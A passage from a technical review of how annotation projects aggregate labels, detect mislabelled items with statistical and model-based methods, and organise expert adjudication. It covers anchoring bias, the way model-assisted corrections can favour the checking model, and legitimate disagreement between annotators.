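An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 0, but only 50% of the time if the difficulty is 2. The disputed posts could count as difficult, and the dissenters would lose less credit for them, though their answers would still count as wrong. Allowing for difficulty also doesn't clearly produce better labels. On the sentence pairs, Paun and colleagues scored 0.93 with a model of both ability and difficulty, the same as with MACE, which ignores difficulty. A model of difficulty alone scored 0.89, no better than a vote.

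Other models allow for groups of annotators. Paun and colleagues tested a version of Dawid–Skene that treats all annotators as members of one population and pulls unusual estimates towards the average. It scored 0.89 on the data from the online game, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary version, probably because the skilled and unskilled players formed two separate groups. Paun and colleagues suggest a model that allows for both groups. Purificato and colleagues extend their proof to some cases with two groups of different reliability. But in both approaches the groups differ only in how well they find the same correct answer.

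To preserve two readings, a model has to allow each group its own answer. The simplest way is to aggregate the groups separately, which would give two unanimous and opposite labels for each disputed post. This requires enough annotators from each group on every item. Someone also has to read the posts, because three people who copied the same chatbot would look just as consistent as three people with a reasonable view. If the project can't separate the groups, it can keep a soft label of 30% "offensive" for these posts.

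## Finding items that are probably mislabelled

Many datasets have only one annotation per item, or publish only the gold labels, so nobody can compare annotators' answers to find mistakes. Annotation error detection instead looks for labels that don't fit with the text, with the labels of similar items or with the answers of language models. A detector either flags items for a person to check or ranks all items from most to least suspicious so the person can start at the top.

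### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 5% of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Correct labels | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Only 24% of the flagged labels are wrong, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in the dataset. This share is the detector's precision. Its recall, the share of all wrong labels that it flags, is 60%. The detector is still useful, since the 1,250 flagged items contain 300 errors, while 1,250 items chosen at random would contain only about 63. But a person needs to check the flagged items, because deleting them all would discard 950 correct labels. If there are only two possible labels, switching every flagged one would raise the number of errors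 from 500 to 1,150.

Precision depends heavily on the share of labels that are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, the same detector would find 60 errors and wrongly flag 990 correct labels, so its precision would be 6%. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked in two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. At that rate, 81% of the labels the detector flagged would be wrong.

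### Identical text with different labels

Some detectors need no trained model. One is variation n-grams, a method Dickinson and Meurers published in 2003 for finding errors in part-of-speech tags. It flags words that occur several times with the same neighbouring words but different labels. Suppose "Japan" appears five times in the phrase "lost to Japan in the final", and annotators labelled it four times as an organisation, meaning the team, and once as a location. The location label is probably a mistake. Requiring more matching neighbours makes it less likely that the word really has two meanings, but also leaves fewer matches.

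*Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) describes a similar inconsistency in CoNLL-2003, a dataset of names in news reports. Its annotators labelled "Fiorentina" as an organisation when it meant the football club, but "Japan" as a location when it meant the national team. Variation n-grams cannot connect these two cases because the words differ. The method raises few false alarms, but it found almost none of the errors in this dataset, where exact contexts rarely repeat. It does not work for whole reviews or posts, which hardly ever repeat word for word.

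### Confident learning

A classifier can learn from similar texts even when none are identical. The project trains it on the dataset's own labels and looks for items where its prediction differs from the label. Because a model can memorise the wrong labels it trains on, the project uses cross-validation. It splits the data into parts, for example ten, then trains on nine and predicts the labels in the tenth. It repeats this until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on that item. When Klie and colleagues skipped cross-validation on a set of film reviews, one detector's recall fell by 64 percentage points.

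That detector was the simplest version, retagging, which flags every item whose label differs from the prediction. It has trouble when the classifier is habitually surer of some labels than of others. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed, therefore gives each label its own threshold:

t_j = the average predicted probability of label j among the items labelled j

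Each item counts towards the label whose probability reaches that label's threshold, or towards the most probable of these if there are several. If this differs from the label the annotator gave, the item is a suspected error. Thresholds can differ between labels. For example, the threshold might be 0.9 for "harmless" but only 0.4 for "offensive", because the classifier is cautious about the rarer label.

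| Label in the dataset | Probability of "harmless" | Probability of "offensive" | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 0.55 | 0.45 | offensive (suspected error) |
| offensive | 0.65 | 0.35 | neither |
| offensive | 0.95 | 0.05 | harmless (suspected error) |

Retagging would flag the second and third posts but not the first.

The next step is to count the suspected errors for each pair of labels. Suppose 9,000 posts have the label "harmless". Of these, 8,000 reach a threshold, and 400 of the 8,000 count towards "offensive". Applying that 5% to all 9,000 posts gives an estimate of 450 errors. Another 1,000 posts have the label "offensive". If 800 of them reach a threshold and 80 of the 800 count towards "harmless", the estimate for all 1,000 is 100 errors. The dataset should therefore have about 550 errors. One way to choose which 550 posts to flag is to subtract the probability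 of the most likely other label from the probability of the post's own label, and take the posts with the lowest results. This can flag posts that the count left out, like the second post, which reached no threshold.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the correct label, not on the individual item. It allows for annotators mistaking leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but it treats all leopards as equally easy to mistake. This assumption is doubtful for many text tasks. Annotators probably misread sarcastic praise much more often than plain praise, and a classifier can learn the same misreading from their labels.

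### How many flags people confirmed

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets, three of text and the rest of images or audio. For each flagged item, or for a random sample of them in the two largest datasets, five crowd workers chose between the existing label, the suggested one, both and neither. The researchers counted the existing label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels they checked were wrong by this measure, and they estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong.

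| Dataset | Flags checked | Counted as wrong | Majority chose the suggested label | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts by topic (20 Newsgroups) | 93 | 82 (88%) | 22 | 43 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 173 | 552 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 302 | 430 |

Many of these were not clear errors. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of the film reviews, or 13% of those flagged. They disagreed on the other 552, which may mean that those reviews were mixed rather than mislabelled.

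Experts also checked photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, to estimate how many errors confident learning missed. They judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones wrong. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, confident learning found only about a quarter of the errors. More than half of the missed errors were in the labels of photographs that fitted both the existing label and the suggested one.

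### Labels that a model learns late or never

Models usually go through their training data several times, and each pass is an epoch. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) proposes recording, after every epoch, the probability the model gives each item's gold label. The mean of these probabilities is the model's confidence in the label, and their standard deviation is its variability.

| Item | Probability of the gold label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
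|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The third item is the most suspicious, because the model keeps predicting a different label whatever it learns from the rest of the data. *Dataset Cartography* reports that such items are often mislabelled, while ambiguous ones help a model reach high accuracy, so a project should not delete every item that is difficult for the model. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), the hard-to-learn items are also those whose text helps a model least in predicting the label. This can happen when the label is wrong, but also when the label is correct and the text is unusual.

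Other detectors of this kind change how the model is trained. One works like a box of flashcards. It shows the model an item more often if the model gets it wrong, and flags the items that the model keeps getting wrong. These methods need one training run, while cross-validation needs ten, and they did about as well in Klie and colleagues' tests.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Klie and colleagues tested 18 detectors on nine English datasets. In three, they planted errors by randomly changing the labels of about 5% of the items. The other six contained labels that people had got wrong or disagreed on. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, for the first three detectors. The last two produce rankings, so for them it gives average precision, a similar measure for ranked lists.

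| Detector | Travel requests (planted) | Parts of speech (planted) | Film reviews (natural) | Names in news (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation n-grams | – | 0.55 | – | 0.02 |
| Retagging | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Confident learning | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Low probability of the gold label | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Low confidence across epochs | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

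Almost every detector did much worse on natural errors, where the best F1 scores here, 0.33 and 0.32, are close to the 0.34 of the hypothetical detector with 24% precision. Retagging also had the best overall F1 of the methods that flag items, despite being one of the simplest.

Planted errors are easier to find because they are made without regard to the text. Random relabelling might turn a request for flights to Boston into a question about meals, which a classifier will easily detect. People tend to confuse labels that are close in meaning and to repeat the same mistake, so the classifier learns the mistake as a rule. Of the 293 errors in CoNLL-2003, Klie and colleagues found that 165 were each detected by fewer than a quarter of the detectors. About three quarters of those 165 were inconsistencies, such as sports teams labelled "location" in some places and "organisation" in others.

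Detectors that count how often each word receives each label found 63% of the inconsistencies of medium difficulty, compared with 31% for retagging, but they missed most plain errors. It therefore makes sense to use both methods together.

The scores on natural errors may be too low. Earlier projects had found the errors in the film reviews and in CoNLL-2003 by checking only the items that one detector flagged, so if a new detector finds an error that the old one missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. The test may therefore also favour detectors that resemble the old one.

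An organisation that regularly audits its annotators can avoid this problem. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, used 42,611 expert-audited ratings of search results for music, videos and apps. They trained a model to predict whether a rating was wrong from the annotator's recent error rate, the time spent, the wording of the query and similar information. Given a random wrong rating and a random correct one, the model assigned the wrong one a higher risk 65% to 75% of the time (chance is 50%). Even this modest ability made audits of the music ratings 40% more efficient.

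### Language models as label checkers

A language model can check labels without first training on them, so it is less likely to copy the annotators' habits. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four models, each with four prompts, to judge whether one text supported another. It averaged their probabilities and looked for items where the average favoured a different label from the dataset's. In one example, a passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The dataset labelled it as not supporting the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016", but the models' average probability that it did was 98%.

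Two experts then reviewed the disputed items without seeing either label. They found that between 28% and 62% of the disputed labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The share was over two thirds when the models' combined confidence was above 95%, so it makes sense to review the most confident disagreements first. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, and current ones are far more capable. The experts did not recheck labels that matched the models' own, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown. If a model memorised a published dataset during training, it may also repeat the dataset's errors instead of catching them.

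Nahum and colleagues also tried correcting training data without human review. They switched the labels that differed from the models' most confident predictions. This improved a smaller model by up to 4% and worked better than deleting those items. Switching the same number of labels at random did not help.

Newer models can still overlook bad questions. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people reviewed 127 questions from tests of models that interpret images, and a majority judged 20 of them badly annotated or ambiguous. A checker that flagged nothing would have agreed with the majority on 84.3% of the questions, because the other 107 were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 also agreed on 84.3%, and GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.2%.

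### Response patterns across many models

Once many models have been evaluated on a benchmark, people can use the results to find faulty questions without reading the text. Suppose six models answer the same set of questions.

| Overall score | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.65 |
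| Suspicious question | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | −0.88 |

One would expect only the best model to answer a hard question correctly. A question is suspicious when the better models disagree with its gold label and the worse ones agree with it, because the label may be wrong.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a benchmark measures a single ability, so success on one question should never make success on another less likely. They ranked questions by their average correlation with all the others, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 had a real fault, though not always a wrong gold label. One automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A safety benchmark asked for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur",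 using "bird" as slang for "woman", and models that misread it and wrote about birds scored better. A sound question can also have negative correlations if it tests a different skill from the rest.

Land uses a more detailed model of each item:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a (ability − difficulty)))

Here *P* is the chance that a model's answer matches the gold label, *c* is roughly the chance of matching it by guessing, and *a* sets how quickly *P* changes with ability. The parameter *d* is the chance that an extremely able model would match the gold label, so it should be near 1 if the label is correct and near 0 if it is wrong. Land fits the formula to each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flags the item if *d* = 0 fits better.

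Of the 200 items ranked most suspicious using results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, 95% were mislabelled. Counting how many of the ten best models rejected the gold label did almost as well, at 91.5%. GPT-5.4 produced the reference labels for these figures by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so the test partly measures whether strong models agree. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 hardly changed the ranking, but the remaining models may share its biases.

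The method needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. That may explain why Klie and colleagues had poor results from an earlier version of it with only four to seven models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

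Even with enough models, a question with a tempting wrong answer can look mislabelled. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger ones all choose the tempting answer. Land notes that response patterns cannot distinguish this case from a wrong gold label, so someone has to read the question.

Flagged items can also point to problems with the models being tested. One model that scores chatbot answers matched 78% of the gold labels that Land's method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the responses alone are not enough to tell which.

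### When models help correct the key that grades them

Using a model to find label errors can favour that model even if every correction is right. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items, 50 of them with wrong gold labels. Two models each give the true answer on 910 of the 950 correctly labelled items and on 30 of the 50 mislabelled ones. Each model's wrong answers on the other 20 mislabelled items match the gold labels, so both models score 93%.

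Now reviewers check every item on which the first model's answer differs from the gold label, and they correct 30 errors. The first model is now marked right on all 30 and still gets credit for the 20 errors it repeated, so its score rises to 96%. If the second model makes its mistakes independently, it will be right on about 18 of the corrected items and will still match about eight of the 20 remaining errors. Its score rises only to 93.6%, so the benchmark now puts the first model 2.4 percentage points ahead, although the two models are equally good.

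Something similar may have affected the results of Nahum and colleagues. After the corrections, GPT-4, which had been one of the checkers, rose from third to first among nine models, while a small model trained on the original labels fell from second to eighth. The accuracy of GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, also rose, from 74% to 83%, although it had not been a checker, so favouring the checkers can't be the whole explanation. But the two models came from the same developer and may share many mistakes.

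*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* acknowledges this bias in its own corrected benchmark and describes several safeguards. The project sent 363 of 4,917 items to three lexicographers because at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed the label. The lexicographers worked separately and did not see the existing label or any model's choice. A rule set in advance required two of the three to support any new label. They changed 211 labels, and the project removed 56 items that had no agreed answer. However, the screen highlighted meanings that earlier annotators or the models had considered plausible, which could have influenced the lexicographers despite instructions not to treat the highlights as hints.

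The project also compared the scores of models from other developers, including one released after the items were flagged, to see whether they improved too. The GPT family did not score highest on the disputed items, which suggests that any advantage was small.

These safeguards cannot catch errors that the checking models share with the gold labels. The other 4,554 items kept their old labels without review, so the project would need to audit a random sample of them to estimate how many errors remain.

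## Expert review of flagged items

Split votes, outlying scores and error detectors all flag items that someone has to read. Experts are expensive, so most projects settle the easy cases first and send them only the rest. Few projects use all five steps below.

| Step | Who decides | What they usually see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | A program | Whether the labels match | Nobody notices a mistake that the annotators share |
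| Third annotator | Another annotator | The item, and sometimes the first two labels | This person may misread the item in the same way |
| Discussion | The original annotators | Each other's labels, names and reasons | The more confident or senior person may win |
| Senior adjudicator | One expert | The existing labels, and sometimes explanations or a model's suggestion | The existing labels may sway the expert |
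| Return for repair | Project staff | Patterns across many items | Annotators may learn to agree instead of judging carefully |

### Which items go to whom

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) had two annotators label each comment in a dataset about Bangladesh's July Uprising. It accepted matching labels, sent the others to a senior validator and passed difficult cases on to a small panel. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, resolved disagreements differently at different stages. When two annotators disagreed, they discussed the item, and a senior researcher decided if they could not agree. When three people had labelled an item, the majority label stood, so the senior researcher decided only the 152 of 3,600 items on which all three differed.

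Numerical ratings need a threshold for review, since small differences are common. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored 4,134 pieces of advice from language models and reviewed any score on which they differed by at least two points. They reread the notes on what a good answer must contain, exchanged written justifications and agreed on a final score, which could be one that neither had given. They tracked one-point differences without reviewing them, because a rater who is always one point higher is probably applying a different standard.

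The routing rule can greatly affect the expert's workload. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) had annotators judge every step of a model's reasoning and the whole response, and a single disputed step sent the entire response to an adjudicator. As a result, 823 of 2,598 responses (32%) needed adjudication. If two annotators agree on 97% of steps, a response with one step has a 3% chance of going to review, but a response with ten steps has a 26% chance. Sending the adjudicator only the disputed step would save time if the step makes sense without the rest.

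When the same kind of disagreement recurs, the instructions probably need revising. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert decides each disputed item, and the project uses the pattern of disagreements to revise its labelling protocol. If experts differ for deeper reasons, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides, which makes the answer more stable, although the project still publishes only one answer.

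*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) shows why it matters to look for patterns across disagreements. Three experienced annotators all agreed on whether a text was stigmatising for 62% of items. In the next round, with one new annotator and two returning ones, this fell to 39%. The new annotator saw stigma in 67% of the items, while the returning annotators saw it in 30% and 25%. An adjudicator correcting these labels one at a time could have missed that the annotators had different thresholds. The project instead held several rounds of discussion and revised its guidelines.

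Returning work can also put pressure on annotators to conform. *PsyGUARD* (2024), a project on suicide risk in counselling conversations, sent a whole batch back whenever its Fleiss' kappa was below 0.6, and repeated this until the batch passed. Annotators can raise kappa by rereading the guidelines, but also by guessing what their colleagues will choose. The kappa to report is therefore the one calculated before anyone revised a label.

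### What reviewing only disagreements misses

Suppose two annotators independently answer yes/no items, and each is right 90% of the time. Both are right on 81% of the items and both are wrong on 1%, so they disagree on the other 18%. An expert who is 95% accurate reviews the disagreements and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 0.9% of all items. Adding the 1% that both annotators got wrong, which the expert doesn't review, 1.9% of the gold labels are wrong. An expert who labelled everything alone would get 5% wrong and have more than five times as many items to read.

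Like the earlier figures for majority votes, this result assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If a further 5% of items misled both annotators in the same way, perhaps because the texts were sarcastic, the outcome for a dataset of 10,000 items would be as follows.

| Items | Number | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading items, both annotators wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Other items, both annotators wrong | 95 | 95 |
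| Other items, annotators disagree | 1,710 | 86 |
| Other items, both annotators right | 7,695 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 681 |

About 6.8% of the labels are now wrong. The expert never sees 595 of these 681 errors, so a better expert would barely help.

The project can detect such errors by having the expert read a random sample of the items on which the annotators agreed. In a sample of 300, about 22 labels would be wrong, compared with about four if there were no misleading items. The expert would also wrongly dispute about 14 correct labels, so a second expert should check the disputed labels before the project counts them as errors. If many of the real errors involve sarcasm, the project can look for other sarcastic texts and have them relabelled.

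*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) compared an algorithm with human graders on photographs of the eye. For one condition, retinal specialists reviewed all the images on which the algorithm and the graders disagreed, plus a random 5% of those on which they agreed.

Medical researchers have long known the danger of checking only disagreements. Retesting only the patients on whom a new diagnostic test and an imperfect older one differ is called discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of the problems this causes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the practice because it produces biased estimates. It gives the new test an unfair advantage, as happens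 when a model helps correct the labels it is scored against.

A classifier in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) may have had this advantage too. It scored 0.950 on one validation measure after what the paper calls a one-sided adjudication. A second annotator then labelled the same 98 items without seeing any existing labels. A third person, also without seeing the labels, decided the 15 items on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. The classifier scored 0.900 against the final labels. The paper acknowledges that the classifier's answers had still influenced which items went to the third person.

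### How suggestions sway reviewers

An adjudicator who sees the existing labels can tell what the annotators disagreed about. But people's judgments tend to drift towards a value they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Most experiments on anchoring in annotation use suggestions from software. Seeing a colleague's label is similar, though adjudicators may trust a colleague more or less than a program.

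Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested five students with months of experience annotating grammar. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected another student's analysis, and two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. None of them knew where the analysis came from. This produced three sets of gold labels. One parser was correct for 82% of words when scored against the set based on human work, but 89% against the set based on its own output. The students had kept many of the parser's choices that they would not have made themselves.

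These were often worse choices. The remaining student compared the versions without knowing their origin. When a reviewer had approved a part-of-speech tag that only this parser had proposed, the student preferred the human-based tag 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the same tag, the student chose the two versions about equally often, so some of the drift was towards equally good alternatives.

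The effect can be much larger on subjective tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers choose themes for 200 quotes from community conversations about Covid-19, with five workers per quote. Workers who saw no suggestions chose, by majority vote, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was scored against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones.

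Agreement between annotators would not have exposed the problem, because it rose when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. The share of suggestions that all five workers chose went from 8% to 38%. This increase came from showing everyone the same answer, though higher agreement is usually taken as a sign of better quality. The suggestions also didn't save time.

Reviewers of factual items can also miss errors, especially when finding them requires knowing the rules. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the errors with altered digits, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. A bonus for the best performers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted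 fewer wrong figures.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for the others). An adjudication form that requires an explanation only when the expert changes a label could have a similar effect, so it seems better to ask for a reason whether or not the label changes.

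Expertise reduces the influence of suggestions but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate. The model improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone followed the model's incorrect estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the model less.

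*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that experts who received suggestions became biased towards them in both of the fields it studied, and that in one field the bias continued after the suggestions stopped. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), however, student annotators corrected many of the wrong suggestions they received.

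It is sensible to have adjudicators choose a label before they see any others, then show them the other labels and explanations and let them revise. Names can stay hidden throughout so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. Adding some items that annotators agreed on would also keep adjudicators from assuming that every item is disputed, and these items can also serve as the random sample.

Recording a reviewer's decisions before and after they see a model's answer makes the model's influence measurable. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) did this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* with 51 school students, who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. According to the dataset's published labels, seeing the model's answer led the students to correct 184 wrong decisions and change 59 right ones to wrong.

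### Whether experts would decide the same way again

Those figures assume that the published labels are correct. Baltay and colleagues therefore had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the same X-rays on a five-grade scale without seeing the labels or one another's grades. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.18, although most of their differences were small. They then discussed the images where they disagreed about whether arthritis was present. Some images that had received the same set of three independent grades ended up with different final grades. These images may have differed in ways the grades did not capture, but the panel had no fixed rule to ensure consistent decisions.

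The panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the model's answer led the students to correct 61 wrong decisions and abandon 40 correct ones, a far smaller benefit than when the decisions were scored against the published labels. The panel gave higher grades on average, so it may have been stricter, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim that it was right and the published labels were wrong.

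Adjudicators can disagree with one another. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which studies how people find errors in medical texts written by language models, measured agreement within three groups: first-round annotators, medical expert adjudicators and fact-checker adjudicators. Krippendorff's alpha was low in all three, partly because errors were rare, and percent agreement was moderate to high. The paper recommends treating an adjudicator's decision as one more view of the item instead of the final truth.

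*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) reports a more reassuring result. Three retinal specialists graded eye images separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. The majority vote of their first grades closely matched the final grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 (a measure of agreement that counts near misses as less serious than large differences). Voting would therefore have done almost as well as discussion. But the same three people produced both sets of grades, so the comparison doesn't show whether another panel would have agreed with them.

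Reviewers can also discuss items in writing. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, two specialists graded each image independently, then took turns revising their grades after seeing each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the image three times, a senior specialist independently decided the grade. Unlike a meeting, this process leaves a record of who changed their grade and when.

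Most projects adjudicate each item only once, so they cannot measure how consistent the adjudication is, and some, such as CEI, have only one adjudicator. An easy test is to give 100 disputed items to a second adjudicator, and to give them to the first one again a few weeks later. If the two adjudicators agree on 80 of 100 yes/no items, are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is right about 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). In the earlier example without misleading items, an expert with this accuracy would leave 3.0% of labels wrong instead of 1.9%. The assumption of 95% accuracy may well be too generous, because the expert sees only the items that other people found hard.

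### Two ways to organise expert review

*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for AI research assistants. It contains 200 research questions from ten academic fields, each with a plan for answering it, a list of evidence and a set of true-or-false statements. After training on a shared set of papers, two experts annotated each question separately. A senior annotator compared their versions and settled any differences through discussion. Before this adjudication, the experts agreed 96.05% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89.

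These high figures are easiest to interpret for the true-or-false statements, because two people could write equally good plans that have little in common. Guo and colleagues also describe a different procedure for the plans, in which one expert wrote a draft and another reviewed it. Berzak and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer is likely to accept parts of a draft that they would not have written themselves.

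*FINCH* (2025), a benchmark of 172 office tasks in finance and accounting, relied on repeated review instead. One expert prepared each task, and usually two others reviewed it. One of the five team members worked only as a reviewer and checked every task. ChatGPT 5.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also flagged possible problems, which people always verified. About 40% of the tasks needed at least one revision, and more than 20 went through three or more rounds of review. The work took over 700 hours, or roughly four hours per task.

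Having experts review an existing draft suits tasks with large spreadsheets, which would take too long to prepare twice and rarely have only one acceptable answer. But because the reviewers start from that draft, the process produces no agreement coefficient. A 40% revision rate shows that reviewers found plenty to change, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. Having one person check everything makes the standard more uniform, but that person's blind spots can affect the whole benchmark.

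### What to record

An adjudication record should let someone else understand the decision and reverse it if necessary. Here is an invented example for a project on offensive language.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and guidelines | Post 412, guidelines version 3 |
| Original labels | Annotator A: offensive, fairly sure; annotator B: harmless, unsure |
| Why it went to review | The labels differ |
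| Decision before seeing the labels | Offensive |
| Decision after seeing the labels and explanations | Ambiguous |
| Reason | The writer may belong to the group that the slur targets, and the post does not reveal this |
| Action | Keep both labels and propose a rule for such posts |

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* keeps much of this information, including both original labels, the annotators' confidence, the validator's decision and the final label. Also recording the reason for the decision helps the project decide similar cases consistently, and an identifier for the adjudicator can show whether one expert is stricter than the others.

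A project can't recover the original labels if it doesn't keep them. For *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), two nurses and two neurologists read patients' notes together and decided as a group whether a drug had caused diarrhoea. They had no written guidelines, and because they recorded no independent labels, nobody could calculate how far they had agreed. Published datasets often lack even basic details. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images, and about a third did not specify how many people had graded each image.

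Without an "ambiguous" option, the adjudicator has to choose a label even when the text doesn't support one. The project also needs a rule for handling ambiguous items. In *SafeTutors*, 57 questions passed one stage of review but seemed not to fit their category at the next. The project removed the 21 that were faulty and flagged but kept the other 36, which were valid but fitted more than one category. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about cancer patients' records and could abstain. The project excluded 29 questions on which both experts abstained and two on which the adjudicator did. Excluding these questions avoids invented answers but also removes unclear cases from the benchmark.

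The "ambiguous" option also needs a clear definition. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers described how AI agents had worked on software, and many of their disagreements were over whether to mark something "unknown" or "not observed". An adjudicator might use "ambiguous" to avoid difficult decisions, so the project should compare how often each adjudicator chooses it.

How a project treats ambiguous items can change its conclusions. Baltay and colleagues examined the cases in which students had accepted a wrong answer from the model, handling the 23 indeterminate X-rays in three ways. When they left those X-rays out or counted them as showing arthritis, every such case was a missed diagnosis. When they counted them as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases were false alarms, although the students' decisions were the same. The researchers could compare all three approaches because they had marked these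 X-rays as indeterminate instead of forcing a grade on them.

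## Telling errors from legitimate disagreement

An adjudicator's decision settles which label a project publishes, but it doesn't show whether the overruled annotator made a mistake. Much of the research on this question uses natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and label the pair "entailment" if the second follows from the first, "contradiction" if the first rules it out, and "neutral" if it could be true or false. The task looks factual, so many projects treated differing answers as noise. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" and argued that this practice ignores real differences in how people read a text.

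### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

If disagreement came only from carelessness, people's ratings would scatter around a single answer. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this with 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Fifty crowd workers rated each pair, using a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

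For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, the pattern that random noise around one true answer would produce. The second could combine several bell curves if the ratings seemed to form separate groups. When the second model also predicted the ten unseen ratings better, the split was unlikely to be due to which people happened to answer.

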